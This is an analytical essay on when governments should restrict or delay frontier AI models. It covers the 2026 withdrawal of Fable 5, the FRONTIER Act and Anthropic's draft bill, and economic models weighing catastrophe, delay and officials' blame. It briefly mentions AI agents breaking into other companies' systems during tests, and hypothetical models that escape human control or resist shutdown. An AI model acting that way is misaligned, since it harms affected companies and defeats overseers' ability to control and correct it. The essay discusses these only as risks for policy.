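In April and May, some of the government's best-known figures on AI argued for wider release, which does not fit the idea of a government that is always too cautious. Public pressure also changed direction. In June, the loudest complaint was that the government had overreacted. By October, after a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' computer systems during tests, many safety advocates feared that a new law would make dangerous models too hard to block.

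### Recalling a model and delaying one

People who lose a model they were using can describe the work they can no longer do, but people waiting for a delayed model have only the developer's word for what they are missing. OpenAI's customers knew that GPT-5.6 was delayed only because Altman announced it.

A delay can still cost as much as a recall. Suppose again that each new model is worth $12 billion a year more to its users than the best alternative.

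| Restriction | Length | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 | 18 days | about $590 million |
| Delay of GPT-5.6 | 12 days | about $390 million |
| A full government review that delays release | 30 days | about $990 million |

The $12 billion figure is invented, and the real costs depend on more than the number of days. A sudden withdrawal does more harm than the table shows because it interrupts work people have already built around the model. A review costs less if the company would have spent the same month on its own tests. But a routine review of every new model could easily cost users more than the withdrawal did, even if nobody wrote an open letter about it.

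After June, the government moved toward intervening before launch. OpenAI accepted a limited launch, Anthropic promised to submit its models in advance, and the August program was built around inspection before release. Besides avoiding criticism, finding a flaw before launch is safer and spares customers disruption. But later mistakes of excessive caution will be harder to see, because under a secret program, a company that wants to stay on good terms with the government could hold a model back for weeks and tell nobody.

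### Why the restriction may or may not have been wrongful

Whether the restriction was wrongful depends on what would have happened if Fable 5 had stayed on sale for those 18 days, which nobody knows. Suppose the withdrawal cost users $590 million and a serious cyberattack would have cost $100 billion. The withdrawal would have been worthwhile if it removed at least a 0.6% chance of such an attack. Even if it removed twice that chance, there would have been a nearly 99% probability of no attack without the withdrawal, so nobody could tell from three uneventful weeks whether the decision was right.

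Fable 5's record after June 30 shows little about the version the government blocked, because the model came back with different safeguards. The government has not published its evidence about the blocked version, and Anthropic's account may be biased because the company lost money.

Opinions of the decision didn't simply follow party lines. The Center for American Progress distrusts the administration and calls its control over AI releases dangerous, but concedes that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same. It objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of legal limits.

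A single case is even weaker evidence of over-designation, which means designating models as dangerous *too often*. To show that, researchers would need a list of the models the government had examined, with the test results and the reasons for each decision, including decisions not to act. GPT-5.5 would be a useful entry because, if it really had the same abilities as Fable 5, the government either restricted Fable 5 for no good reason or wrongly left GPT-5.5 alone.

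### Proposals that would change officials' incentives

Ball and Londoño both oppose an "FDA for AI", but they think the real FDA treats companies more fairly than the White House treated Anthropic. The FDA can refuse a drug only for reasons that Congress has listed. It must explain the refusal in writing, and the company can appeal, eventually to a court. The FDA's critics usually complain that its procedures cause delay, but in June 2026 there were no procedures to prevent a hasty decision.

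The main bill in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It covers risks that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. If such a risk is imminent, the bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend the model in stages.

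1. A provisional order takes effect at once and lasts up to 45 days. The secretary must normally give the company a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this in an emergency.
2. The company can demand a hearing, at which the government has to show that the evidence supports the order. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. A final order requires written findings, which the secretary must publish with any necessary redactions. It lapses after 90 days unless the secretary makes a new finding based on current facts.

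Congress would get a copy of each order within three days, and every order would have to include the conditions for ending it. The secretary could also suspend a model that a company was only developing or using internally, which a veto on release would not cover.

The expiry date may be the bill's most useful part. It lets a restricted model back on the market unless an official signs a new finding, whereas an open-ended ban keeps the model off the market if officials do nothing. Given omission bias, the expiry date would take away some of the protection that officials get from leaving a restriction in place.

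The bill would have changed less in a case like Fable 5. That episode lasted 18 days, less time than a provisional order lasts, and until a final order replaced the provisional one, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. The secretary would not have to publish the provisional order, only the decision to rescind it. Still, Anthropic would have received a statement of the government's reasons and a description of what it had to fix.

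The bill also requires the largest developers to hire independent evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluators must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, considering the size and probability of both. This test is much like the threshold formula for a regulator who cares about society as a whole. But an evaluator would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. No similar rule punishes an evaluator for demanding needless restrictions, so evaluators would have a reason to be too strict. The need to win business from developers would push them to be more lenient, and the bill also protects them from nearly all lawsuits.

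Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, would make it much harder to block a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the bill uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and requires the danger to be foreseeable and imminent. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a federal court before the court blocked anything.

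| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | The secretary of commerce | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| When a court can review the case | After a final order | Before any block |
| Who checks the evaluators | The Commerce Department licenses them | They certify themselves |
| Losses to users from a block | An emergency order need not weigh them | The court must weigh them |

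The provision in the last row directly addresses the drug critics' complaint, because it would make the court consider the people who lose a useful model. However, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving a model on the market. The objection is a little unfair, since the government would already have to prove a grave danger before the court weighed anything. But an explicit instruction about only one kind of harm could tilt a close case toward the companies.

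Moving the decision to a court would change who gets the blame. Federal judges serve for life, so they have less to fear from hearings or bad press than officials do. Officials could then protect themselves by requesting a block in doubtful cases and blaming the judge if the request was denied. That might lead to too many requests but not too many blocks, provided judges can follow the technical evidence.

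The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is too slow for AI. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he argues that some mistakes with frontier models would be permanent, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it later. He thinks the government's handling of Fable 5 damaged relations with allies, and he doesn't defend it. He wants the government to have a formal power to do the same thing, with a quick challenge in court afterward.

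Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, told the critics that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He promised to rewrite the draft's limits on state laws, and said the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. The second claim seems to conflict with Stanciuc's report that the draft would stop any other agency or official from suspending a model. If Cimino is right, the government could still have done what it did on June 12.

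By early December Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic's draft was still a proposal. An administration could again use export controls to withdraw a model, with no new duty to publish its reasons or set an end date.

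## Whether a chance of catastrophe makes extra caution right

A drug harms only the people who take it, and regulators can pull it off the market. Some people think an advanced AI model could do far greater, irreversible harm by helping someone start a pandemic or by escaping human control. If they are right, caution that would be excessive for drugs could be correct, or even insufficient, for some AI models.

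### Adding a catastrophe to the formula

In the simple approval formula, society should release a product when the expected harm, pH, is smaller than the expected benefit lost by restricting it, (1 − p)B. Suppose release also adds a probability q of a catastrophe that costs K. The condition becomes:

pH + qK < (1 − p)B

Solved for the chance of ordinary harm, this is:

p < (B − qK) / (B + H)

If qK is larger than B, society should refuse the product however low p is, even if the product is otherwise certain to be harmless. The table shows how likely a catastrophe has to be to cancel benefits of different sizes, which is B/K in each case.

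| Lives saved by an otherwise harmless product | Chance of human extinction that cancels the benefit | Chance of a disaster killing 10 million that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 60 million | 1 in 133 | None (even a certain disaster costs less) |

For nearly all drugs, qK is close to zero and the formula works as before. For an AI model with a small probability of extremely harmful outcomes, qK can outweigh everything else. If release also added a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction, the regulator who felt only a tenth of the lost benefit, and so refused anything with more than a 9% chance of harm, would have the right standard by accident.

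Here q is how much releasing this particular model raises the probability of catastrophe. It is much smaller than the total risk from AI, and using the total risk in its place makes almost any restriction look justified.

### Mistakes that nobody can reverse

The formula includes only release and refusal, but a regulator can also wait. In a 1974 paper on developing natural areas that nobody could later restore, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why waiting is worth more when one of the choices is permanent.

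Suppose that developing a valley is worth $100 million, and that leaving it wild will turn out to be worth either $40 million or $140 million, with equal odds. Leaving it wild is worth $90 million on average, so an owner who had to choose today should develop. But if the owner will learn the true value in ten years, he can wait, then develop if it is $40 million and preserve the valley if it is $140 million. That plan is worth $120 million on average. The extra $20 million is the option value of waiting, and even an owner who doesn't dislike risk should wait if the lost decade of income costs less than that.

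Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to technologies such as AI. In their model, the economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back. Society learns simply by watching, since each year without a disaster makes one a little less likely. The best policy is therefore to adopt slowly at first and speed up as confidence grows.

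In their model, faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so rapid improvement increases the potential damage. Rapid improvement also makes the distant future so rich that losing the technology's benefits for a few early years hardly matters. It favors slower adoption only in sectors where the damage would exceed the technology's benefits. Where the damage would be smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

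In one numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so, it arrives after 20 years on average. Damage is one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors that have adopted the new technology can't go back to the old one. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if the new one improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

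These numbers are less alarming for AI companies than they look. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. In the 2.6% case, nobody adopts it for about the first 18 years under their formula, partly because there is so little to gain. An AI model that is already very useful would justify an earlier start. The example is also about how widely an economy uses a technology, not whether to release one model. But the disaster in the example is far milder than extinction, since the economy carries on afterward.

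### When regulators can learn only from use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, instead assumes that harm is discovered only when people use AI, and that wider use makes discovery more likely.

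Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and there is a 35% chance that it also does damage of 3 in each. Using it loses an average of 0.05 per period (1 − 0.35 × 3), so a regulator who could never learn whether it does damage should refuse it. Now suppose that full use in the first period reveals any damage and the regulator can then stop. Society still loses an average of 0.05 in the first period, but it has a 65% chance of gaining 1 in the second, for an average total gain of 0.60. A regulator who is somewhat pessimistic about AI should therefore release it quickly to learn whether it does damage.

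If nobody can reverse the adoption, full use loses 0.05 in both periods. The best plan is then to start with a little under half of the possible use, which still gains about 0.10 on average. So irreversibility weakens the argument for learning by doing but doesn't always defeat it. If researchers could discover the harm in a laboratory, learning by doing would be no reason to hurry.

Gans points out that laboratory tests are poor at predicting how people will change their behavior. For example, it may take years of ordinary use to understand how a new chatbot affects students. The drug critics are right that a regulator learns more about harms like this by allowing a product's release than by refusing it.

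Extinction differs from smaller harms because no one would survive to learn from it. Society could still learn from smaller accidents, such as a failed attack that a model helped with, but only if they happen first and people recognize them as warnings.

Sam Altman takes a position close to Gans's. In an interview quoted in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025), he said the only way to deal with the risks was "to ship product and learn". The three economists favor a more cautious approach. The regulator would let a company release a model at once if uncertainty about its harm to society is low. If uncertainty is high, the regulator would first limit release to a test group, then approve or withdraw the model based on the results.

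Suppose a model has a 40% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 60% chance of causing 1,000 deaths. Releasing it to everyone would cause a net 200 deaths on average, while testing it on 1% of users would cause a net two. If the test reveals whether the model saves lives or causes deaths, the regulator can release it only in the first case. Testing first would then save nearly 400 lives on average.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that testing with approval does better than an ordinary tax on harm or making companies pay for damage. Companies tend to be more optimistic than the public about their own products, so the prospect of paying for damage later deters them too little, and the regulator can't see how optimistic they are. The law also limits how much a company can lose. In an earlier version of the work, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), companies also choose how ambitious a model to build,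 and testing with approval doesn't guarantee the best outcome.

The plan depends on two assumptions that fail in the worst cases: that the regulator can fully reverse the first release, and that a small test does little harm. The second is reasonable for bad medical advice, since 1% of users would receive about 1% of it. But a single member of the test group might use the model to make a weapon, and a model capable of escaping human control might do so during the test. A regulator therefore needs to test for catastrophic abilities in secure laboratories before any release, but can use a limited release to look for ordinary harms.

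### The deaths that AI might prevent

If AI would cure diseases, people would also die because of delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make AI risk a serious subject, has in effect made the largest version of the invisible graveyard argument. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could prevent most of those deaths, including those from aging. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette.

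His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If aging stopped and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. A launch that might kill everyone then raises life expectancy as long as:

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

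A 97% limit sounds absurd because few people would take a gamble almost certain to kill them and everyone they knew. The limit follows from counting the 1,000th extra year of life as fully as the first and from considering only two choices. Bostrom later relaxes both assumptions and calculates how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. In most of these calculations, the best delay is between zero and several years.

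Those delays would be longer with a more realistic death rate. Bostrom assumes that everyone has the same constant chance of dying and an average of 40 years left, which implies that 2.5% of people die each year. The actual figure is about 0.75%, because most deaths come late in life. The table shows the results of his basic formula with each rate.

| Initial risk that a launch kills everyone | Yearly reduction in that risk | Best delay at Bostrom's death rate | Best delay at 0.75% a year |
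|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | A tenth | None | None |
| 5% | Half | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | A tenth | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | Half | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |

Eleven years is a little too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Still, the change from eight months to roughly a decade comes from a single assumption unrelated to AI.

Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. So he suggests reaching that point quickly and then pausing briefly before wide use, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When tests are available, he argues, the regulator should launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date.

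In *The AI Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) weighs faster economic growth and longer life from AI against the risk that it kills everyone. Whether society should keep using such an AI depends heavily on how much people value becoming richer once they are already rich. Suppose every doubling of income brings the same gain in well-being. People should then accept a one-in-three chance of extinction over 40 years (about 1% a year) for a 50-fold rise in consumption, according to *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR. If the risk were twice as high, they should never use the AI.

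More cautious people, for whom extra wealth matters less and less as they get richer, should accept a total chance of catastrophe of about 2% or less. But if AI would also halve death rates, even they should accept around 25%, because more years of life remain valuable to someone who is already rich. The case for taking large risks with AI therefore depends mostly on its medical benefits.

Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), uses the US government's usual figure of about $10 million per life saved. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than average annual output per person. He estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of 0.3%. In most of the cases he considers, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of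 national output a year on reducing AI risk would be justified, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

The two results are consistent. Someone can accept a large risk when the only alternative is to give up AI forever, and still sacrifice a great deal to reduce that risk, for example by accepting a delay.

These calculations are fragile, though. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* to ask whether society should pause AI. In August 2025, Houlden added a note that a coding error had affected the published results on pauses, and that the corrected code found some cases in which a pause was best.

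### The break-even point for a one-year delay

Regulators rarely choose between AI now and AI never. It is more useful for them to estimate how much safer a year's delay would have to make the world to be worthwhile than to rely on the 97% or one-in-three figure.

About 60 million people die each year, out of some 8 billion. Suppose AI would prevent a fraction f of those deaths. A year's delay then costs 60 million × f lives. If the delay also cuts the chance of extinction by r, it saves an expected 8 billion × r lives. The two are equal when:

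r = 60 million × f / 8 billion = 0.75% × f

A delay that sets back all later AI progress by a year has to cut the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points to break even if AI would eventually prevent every death. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, a cut of 0.075 points, or about one in 1,300, is enough. The threshold is much lower when the delay holds back only one model. If 60,000 people died because that model arrived a year late, the delay would break even by cutting the chance of extinction by one in 133,000.

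Counting years of life instead of lives halves the break-even point. People who die in a given year are older than average, so a cure from AI might have given them about 20 more years, while extinction would take about 40 from the average person. The adjustment disappears if AI would also stop aging, because then young and old alike would lose centuries by dying.

Counting future generations changes the answer much more. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, extinction would prevent some 130 billion births over the next 1,000 years.

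| Who or what counts | Break-even cut if AI would prevent all deaths | Break-even cut if AI would prevent a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Lives of people alive now | 0.75 points | 0.075 points |
| Their years of life, with ordinary lifespans | about 0.38 points | about 0.038 points |
| People alive now and those born in the next 1,000 years | about 0.04 points | about 0.004 points |

Philosophers disagree about whether preventing someone's birth is a loss comparable to a death. Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, deliberately leaves out future people, though he argued in 2003 that even a very long delay could be worthwhile for their sake if it made extinction less likely. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic complained that people would quote its calculation in favor of speed although it had almost no relevance to policy. Bostrom replied that he would not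 defend counting only existing people as the correct view, but that it could be part of a more plausible one.

Even under the assumptions in the first row of the table, some delay is worthwhile if safety research works. If the initial risk is 20% and a year of research cuts it by a tenth, the first year removes two percentage points, well above the 0.75 points needed to break even. If a year of waiting achieved nothing, no delay would be worthwhile on any of these views. The central disagreement is therefore about what a delay would accomplish, and nobody has good data on that.

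### Very small probabilities

One objection is that this kind of arithmetic can justify any restriction. If K is large enough, a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe outweighs any benefit, and someone could propose a chance that small for any software, even a spell checker.

The objection is much weaker when only living people count, because a catastrophe can then kill at most about 8 billion people. A one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction is then an expected loss of less than a hundredth of a life, which the benefits of a useful spell checker easily outweigh. The problem becomes serious when the count includes trillions of possible future people, and anyone who includes them needs another way to keep invented dangers from dominating every decision.

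It is just as easy to invent benefits as catastrophes. A spell checker might also save humanity by correcting an error in the instructions for a vaccine. Without evidence for either story, there is little reason to think the catastrophe is more likely. A regulator should therefore require evidence that the model makes a specific route to catastrophe easier before giving qK any weight.

Another proposal is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, but this fails when the same decision comes up repeatedly. A regulator who ignored a one-in-100,000 risk on each of 1,000 models would accept a total risk of about 1%.

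Many experts do not think the danger from AI as a whole is tiny. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a survey of AI experts whose median estimate of existential risk was about 10%. Such estimates are guesses, since nobody has observed a relevant case, and they are a poor guide to the risk from any single model. But they make it hard to dismiss all concern about AI as an argument that relies on tiny probabilities. That objection properly applies to a regulator who uses a 10% risk from all future AI to block a model that adds almost nothing to that risk.

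### The dangers of waiting

Delay can also raise the chance of a catastrophe. A more capable AI might help stop a pandemic or prevent a war, and delay postpones that help. Bostrom cites a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which humanity can already build weapons that could destroy it but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. In that model, faster growth could make long-run survival more likely even if it increased the danger at first.

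These risks limit how long anyone should wait, even someone who cares mainly about future generations. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compares the dangers of deploying AI with those that build up during the wait. Roughly, humanity should keep waiting as long as a year of safety research reduces the risk from AI by more than the year adds from everything else.

Suppose that other catastrophes have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, that successful AI would remove this danger, and that safety research cuts AI risk by a tenth each year. Waiting stops being worthwhile once AI risk falls to about 1%, because another year of research would lower it by only 0.1 percentage points, the same as the yearly risk from other catastrophes. If research reduced risk more slowly, it would make sense to stop waiting at a higher risk. Binder was surprised by how easily it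 could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent.

How a government imposes a delay also matters. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programs. Computers would keep improving during the pause, so progress could be dangerously sudden afterward. The pause might also never end. If it came too early, it might seem pointless and make people unwilling to accept a later, more useful one.

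He finds some pauses less worrying than others. A company that leads its rivals by six months can spend that time on safety, and its pause ends by itself when the others catch up. A government ban lasts longer and is harder to lift. An international ban could stop work from moving abroad, but it would need a powerful enforcement system, which could itself become dangerous.

These are good arguments against long or badly designed pauses, but they are weaker against holding back a single model for a month while experts look for a particular danger. Some of the dangers that build up during a delay would also come from AI itself. If criminals could use an existing model to design a disease, faster progress might help find a cure, but restricting that model would help too.

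### When another model is just as dangerous

A restriction lowers q only if it makes the catastrophe less likely worldwide. The main doubt about withdrawing Fable 5 was whether this would reduce the overall risk while GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. Blocking the more careful company's model could increase the risk if users switched to one with weaker safeguards.

The relevant risk is the risk with the model on the market minus the risk without it. Suppose the chance of a man-made pandemic that kills 10 million people is 1% this year with the model available and 0.99% without it. The model adds a chance of one in 10,000, so restricting it saves an expected 1,000 lives. That is far fewer than the 100,000 expected deaths from the total risk of 1%, but still enough to matter.

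Even a small reduction in risk can therefore justify a restriction when the potential disaster is large, but someone has to show that the restriction would reduce the risk. A test in which the new model helped people complete a dangerous task that they could not complete with older models would be evidence of this. A restriction could also reduce the risk by giving defenders a head start, which was Anthropic's reason for holding back Mythos.

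A veto on release also does not prevent dangers that arise inside the company. If a model might escape human control, a regulator who blocked its sale but let the developer keep using it would deny the public the model's benefits while leaving most of the risk in place.

### Models with and without a catastrophic tail

Most AI products could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. A program that reads medical scans can miss cancers, and a hiring tool can treat thousands of applicants unfairly, but people can discover these harms and switch the software off. For such products qK is practically zero, so the drug critics' arguments and Gans's point about learning from use apply fully.

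The case for extra caution is strongest for a model that could give one person the means to kill millions, or that could act against its developers' wishes and resist being shut down. It is also stronger for open-weight models, which nobody can recall. The case is moderate for models that could enable cyberattacks. An attack that costs $100 billion would be a disaster, but a country can usually recover from it, so the benefits lost by restricting the model count for more.

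Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a similar division by use. The regulator would let people adopt the technology where it could do little damage, and keep it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. This would preserve many of the benefits, though the regulator would have to know roughly which sectors are dangerous.

With a general-purpose model, the nearest equivalent is to restrict only the dangerous ability. Suppose that releasing a model without restrictions would save 10,000 lives, and that a narrow filter on questions about making diseases more contagious would delay research that would have saved 100 of them. Blocking the model entirely would make sense only if it reduced the chance of a pandemic killing 10 million people by at least one in 1,000, while the filter would need to reduce that chance by only one in 100,000.

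## Whether regulators would be too cautious about catastrophes

Even if regulators should be stricter about models that might cause a catastrophe, their officials may not want to be. Officials fear blame, but blame can do only so much harm to one person, and the worst disasters do far more harm than that.

### A penalty with an upper limit

The formula for a regulator who cares only about blame assumed that the penalty grows in proportion to the harm. In practice, the worst an official usually faces is disgrace or dismissal, so the penalty stops growing once the harm is large enough to cause either.

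Suppose, as before, that restricting a harmless product leads to 1,000 deaths and the official feels a tenth of that loss. Her penalty for a bad release rises with the number of deaths but is capped at the equivalent of 1,000 deaths. These numbers are illustrative. The table shows the highest chance of harm that society should accept and the highest that two kinds of official would accept.

| Deaths if the product is harmful | Society | Official who cares only about blame | Official who cares equally about blame and the public |
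|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | about 9% | about 35% |
| 10,000 | about 9% | about 9% | about 9% |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.1% | about 9% | about 0.11% |

The bias makes officials too strict when a product could kill fewer than 10,000 people, as the drug critics say, and too lenient when it could kill more. For example, releasing a product with a 5% chance of killing a million people would cause 50,000 deaths on average, while refusing it would cause 950. But an official who cares only about blame would release it, because she expects a penalty of 50 for releasing it and 95 for refusing it.

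The turning point is the maximum penalty divided by the share of the lost benefit that the official feels (1,000 / 0.1 = 10,000 deaths). If she felt only a hundredth of the lost benefit, she would stay too strict up to 100,000 deaths. So the less weight officials give to the people who lose from a restriction, the larger a disaster has to be before they become too lenient about it.

An official who cares about the public as much as about blame gets the largest case almost exactly right, because her concern for the public has no upper limit. The cap on blame therefore leads to serious neglect only if officials care mostly about themselves or if their concern for victims is also capped.

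Delay can reduce the expected penalty further. If the official has only a one-in-ten chance of still being in the job when the disaster happens, and nobody penalizes her after she leaves, her largest expected penalty falls from 1,000 to 100. She would then release a product with almost a 50% chance of killing a million people.

### Disasters without a precedent

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, calls the neglect of rare, extreme risks "the tragedy of the uncommons" in a 2016 paper of that name. The phrase plays on the "tragedy of the commons", in which people who share a resource, such as a fishery, each take too much and ruin it. Societies often learn to prevent that, because the catch shrinks and prices rise while there is still time to act. Wiener pointed out in a 2005 review of *Catastrophe*, a book by the judge Richard Posner, that an asteroid or an engineered disease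 may give no such warning.

Wiener's *Risk and Regulatory Policy*, a set of slides from a 2010 conference talk, lists several reasons catastrophic risks are neglected. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example, and an unprecedented disaster has no examples. Preventing such a disaster brings no quick financial or political reward. Threats of punishment don't deter people who expect a bailout, or who know that the disaster would destroy the institutions that could punish them.

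Another cause is "mass numbing", in which people's concern does not keep up with the number of victims. This undermines the table's hopeful column. If the official's concern for the public also stopped growing at 1,000 deaths, she would accept a 35% chance of killing a million people, just as she would for a thousand.

Ordinary people usually worry more than experts about unusual but memorable dangers, but Wiener thinks they worry less than experts about dangers that have never happened.

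AI fits this only partly. Most Americans already tell pollsters that AI is advancing too quickly, and decades of films about hostile machines have made an AI disaster easier to picture than a particle accelerator accident, another of Wiener's examples. In his 2005 review, Wiener also acknowledges research showing that people sometimes exaggerate rare and dreaded risks. But people who tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast may not punish an official who fails to slow it down.

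### Votes for relief but not for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, used disaster spending to measure how voters treat politicians who prevent harm. They studied the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in nearly all of America's roughly 3,100 counties. For each county, they added up federal disaster spending over the three years before an election, counting relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, separately from preparedness, such as flood defenses. Then they checked whether the president's party did better where spending had risen, after allowing for each county's usual politics and for national swings.

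Raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points for the president's party, at a cost of about $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending produced no detectable gain in votes.

Yet preparedness seems to have been a very good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it prevented about $7 of damage in the next election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The margin of error on the $7 runs from under $2 to about $13. The $7 is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, and the next project on the list would probably save less. Still, the government was spending $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

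Voters rewarded only the relief that went directly to individuals. Money for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, had no clear effect. Blocking a dangerous AI model is much more like building a flood wall than mailing a check, because it protects everybody slightly and nobody can see what it prevented. If a regulator stopped a pandemic by blocking a model, the people saved would be as hard to identify as the victims of excessive caution. They would not know they had been saved, only that the government had kept a useful product from them.

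*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the idea that voters don't value prevention. In the researchers' 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% would put prevention before relief and 20% would do the opposite. Respondents also rated imaginary governors running for reelection. A governor gained 3.3 times as much support by spending more on prevention as by spending more on relief, even though respondents read that the governor had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for it. Voters also approved nine of the 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness that the researchers studied, though some took place soon after a disaster.

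The two studies are compatible, because Gilens and colleagues told respondents what each governor had done. In a real campaign, few voters hear about a flood that didn't happen. Politicians may also misjudge the public, since legislators typically assume that people care more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. A regulator that published what it found in a dangerous model might therefore get more credit for blocking it than officials expect, but it would get very little under a secret program like the White House's.

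### Rules that follow deaths

If prevention earns little credit, politicians may wait for a disaster before they act. American railroads are a well-documented case. In August 1969 two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't make rules, then recommended what is now called positive train control, a system that automatically stops a train when its driver makes a dangerous mistake. The Federal Railroad Administration, which can make rules, was not interested. According to The Daily Beast, it called the frequency of accidents caused by incapacitated drivers "so very small".

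In September 2008, a train driver who was texting ran a red signal in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within weeks, after 38 years of discussion, Congress required railroads to install positive train control, which automatically stops trains to prevent such crashes (Los Angeles Times, *The U.S. finally has a system to prevent deadly rail accidents*, 2021). The railroads finished installing it at the end of 2020, five years after the original deadline. By then, the National Transportation Safety Board had investigated 154 accidents that the system would have prevented (NTSB, 2021). Those accidents killed nearly 300 people, according to Safety+Health's *'Finish the job'*.

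The Federal Railroad Administration estimated in *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010), the rule that carried out the new law, that the costs would be roughly $10 billion to $13 billion over 20 years and the safety benefits less than $700 million. Nearly 300 deaths in 50 years is about six a year, or 120 over 20 years. Even the lower cost would be about $80 million for each life saved, before counting injuries and damage, or eight times the government's usual figure. The regulator that dismissed the idea in 1970 may have been right about the costs and benefits, and Congress may have overreacted in 2008. Either way, the 25 deaths had more influence than the estimates.

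American drug law developed in a similar way. Congress passed the 1938 law after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the 1962 law after thalidomide. But these examples can overstate how often disasters lead to laws, because people remember the disasters that did. In *Recalibrating Risk* (2014), Wiener points out that some crises change little and that some rules are adopted without a crisis. He also suggests that people in a safer society may find each accident more scandalous, which would make overreaction more likely as accidents become rarer.

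Waiting for the first disaster before regulating is a terrible plan when that disaster might kill millions. It is tolerable when the disaster kills 25 people, since the survivors can write a rule and later correct it if it proves too burdensome.

### The dispute over what governments would do about AI

The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (not the economist Alex Tabarrok of the "invisible graveyard") argues in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024) that omission bias and well-organized interest groups would lead governments to impose too many costly rules on ordinary uses of AI. He predicts that governments would also neglect the largest risks, because most of the victims of a global catastrophe live abroad or in the future and can't vote in the next election.

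He also expects governments to add to those risks by racing to build military AI. He cites the precedent of nuclear technology, where states restricted civilian power while building enough weapons to threaten civilization. Another precedent he cites is America's main environmental review law, which he says now holds up solar and wind farms while exempting some oil and gas projects. He thinks that if safety campaigners got the strong AI law they wanted, other interests would eventually use it for their own purposes.

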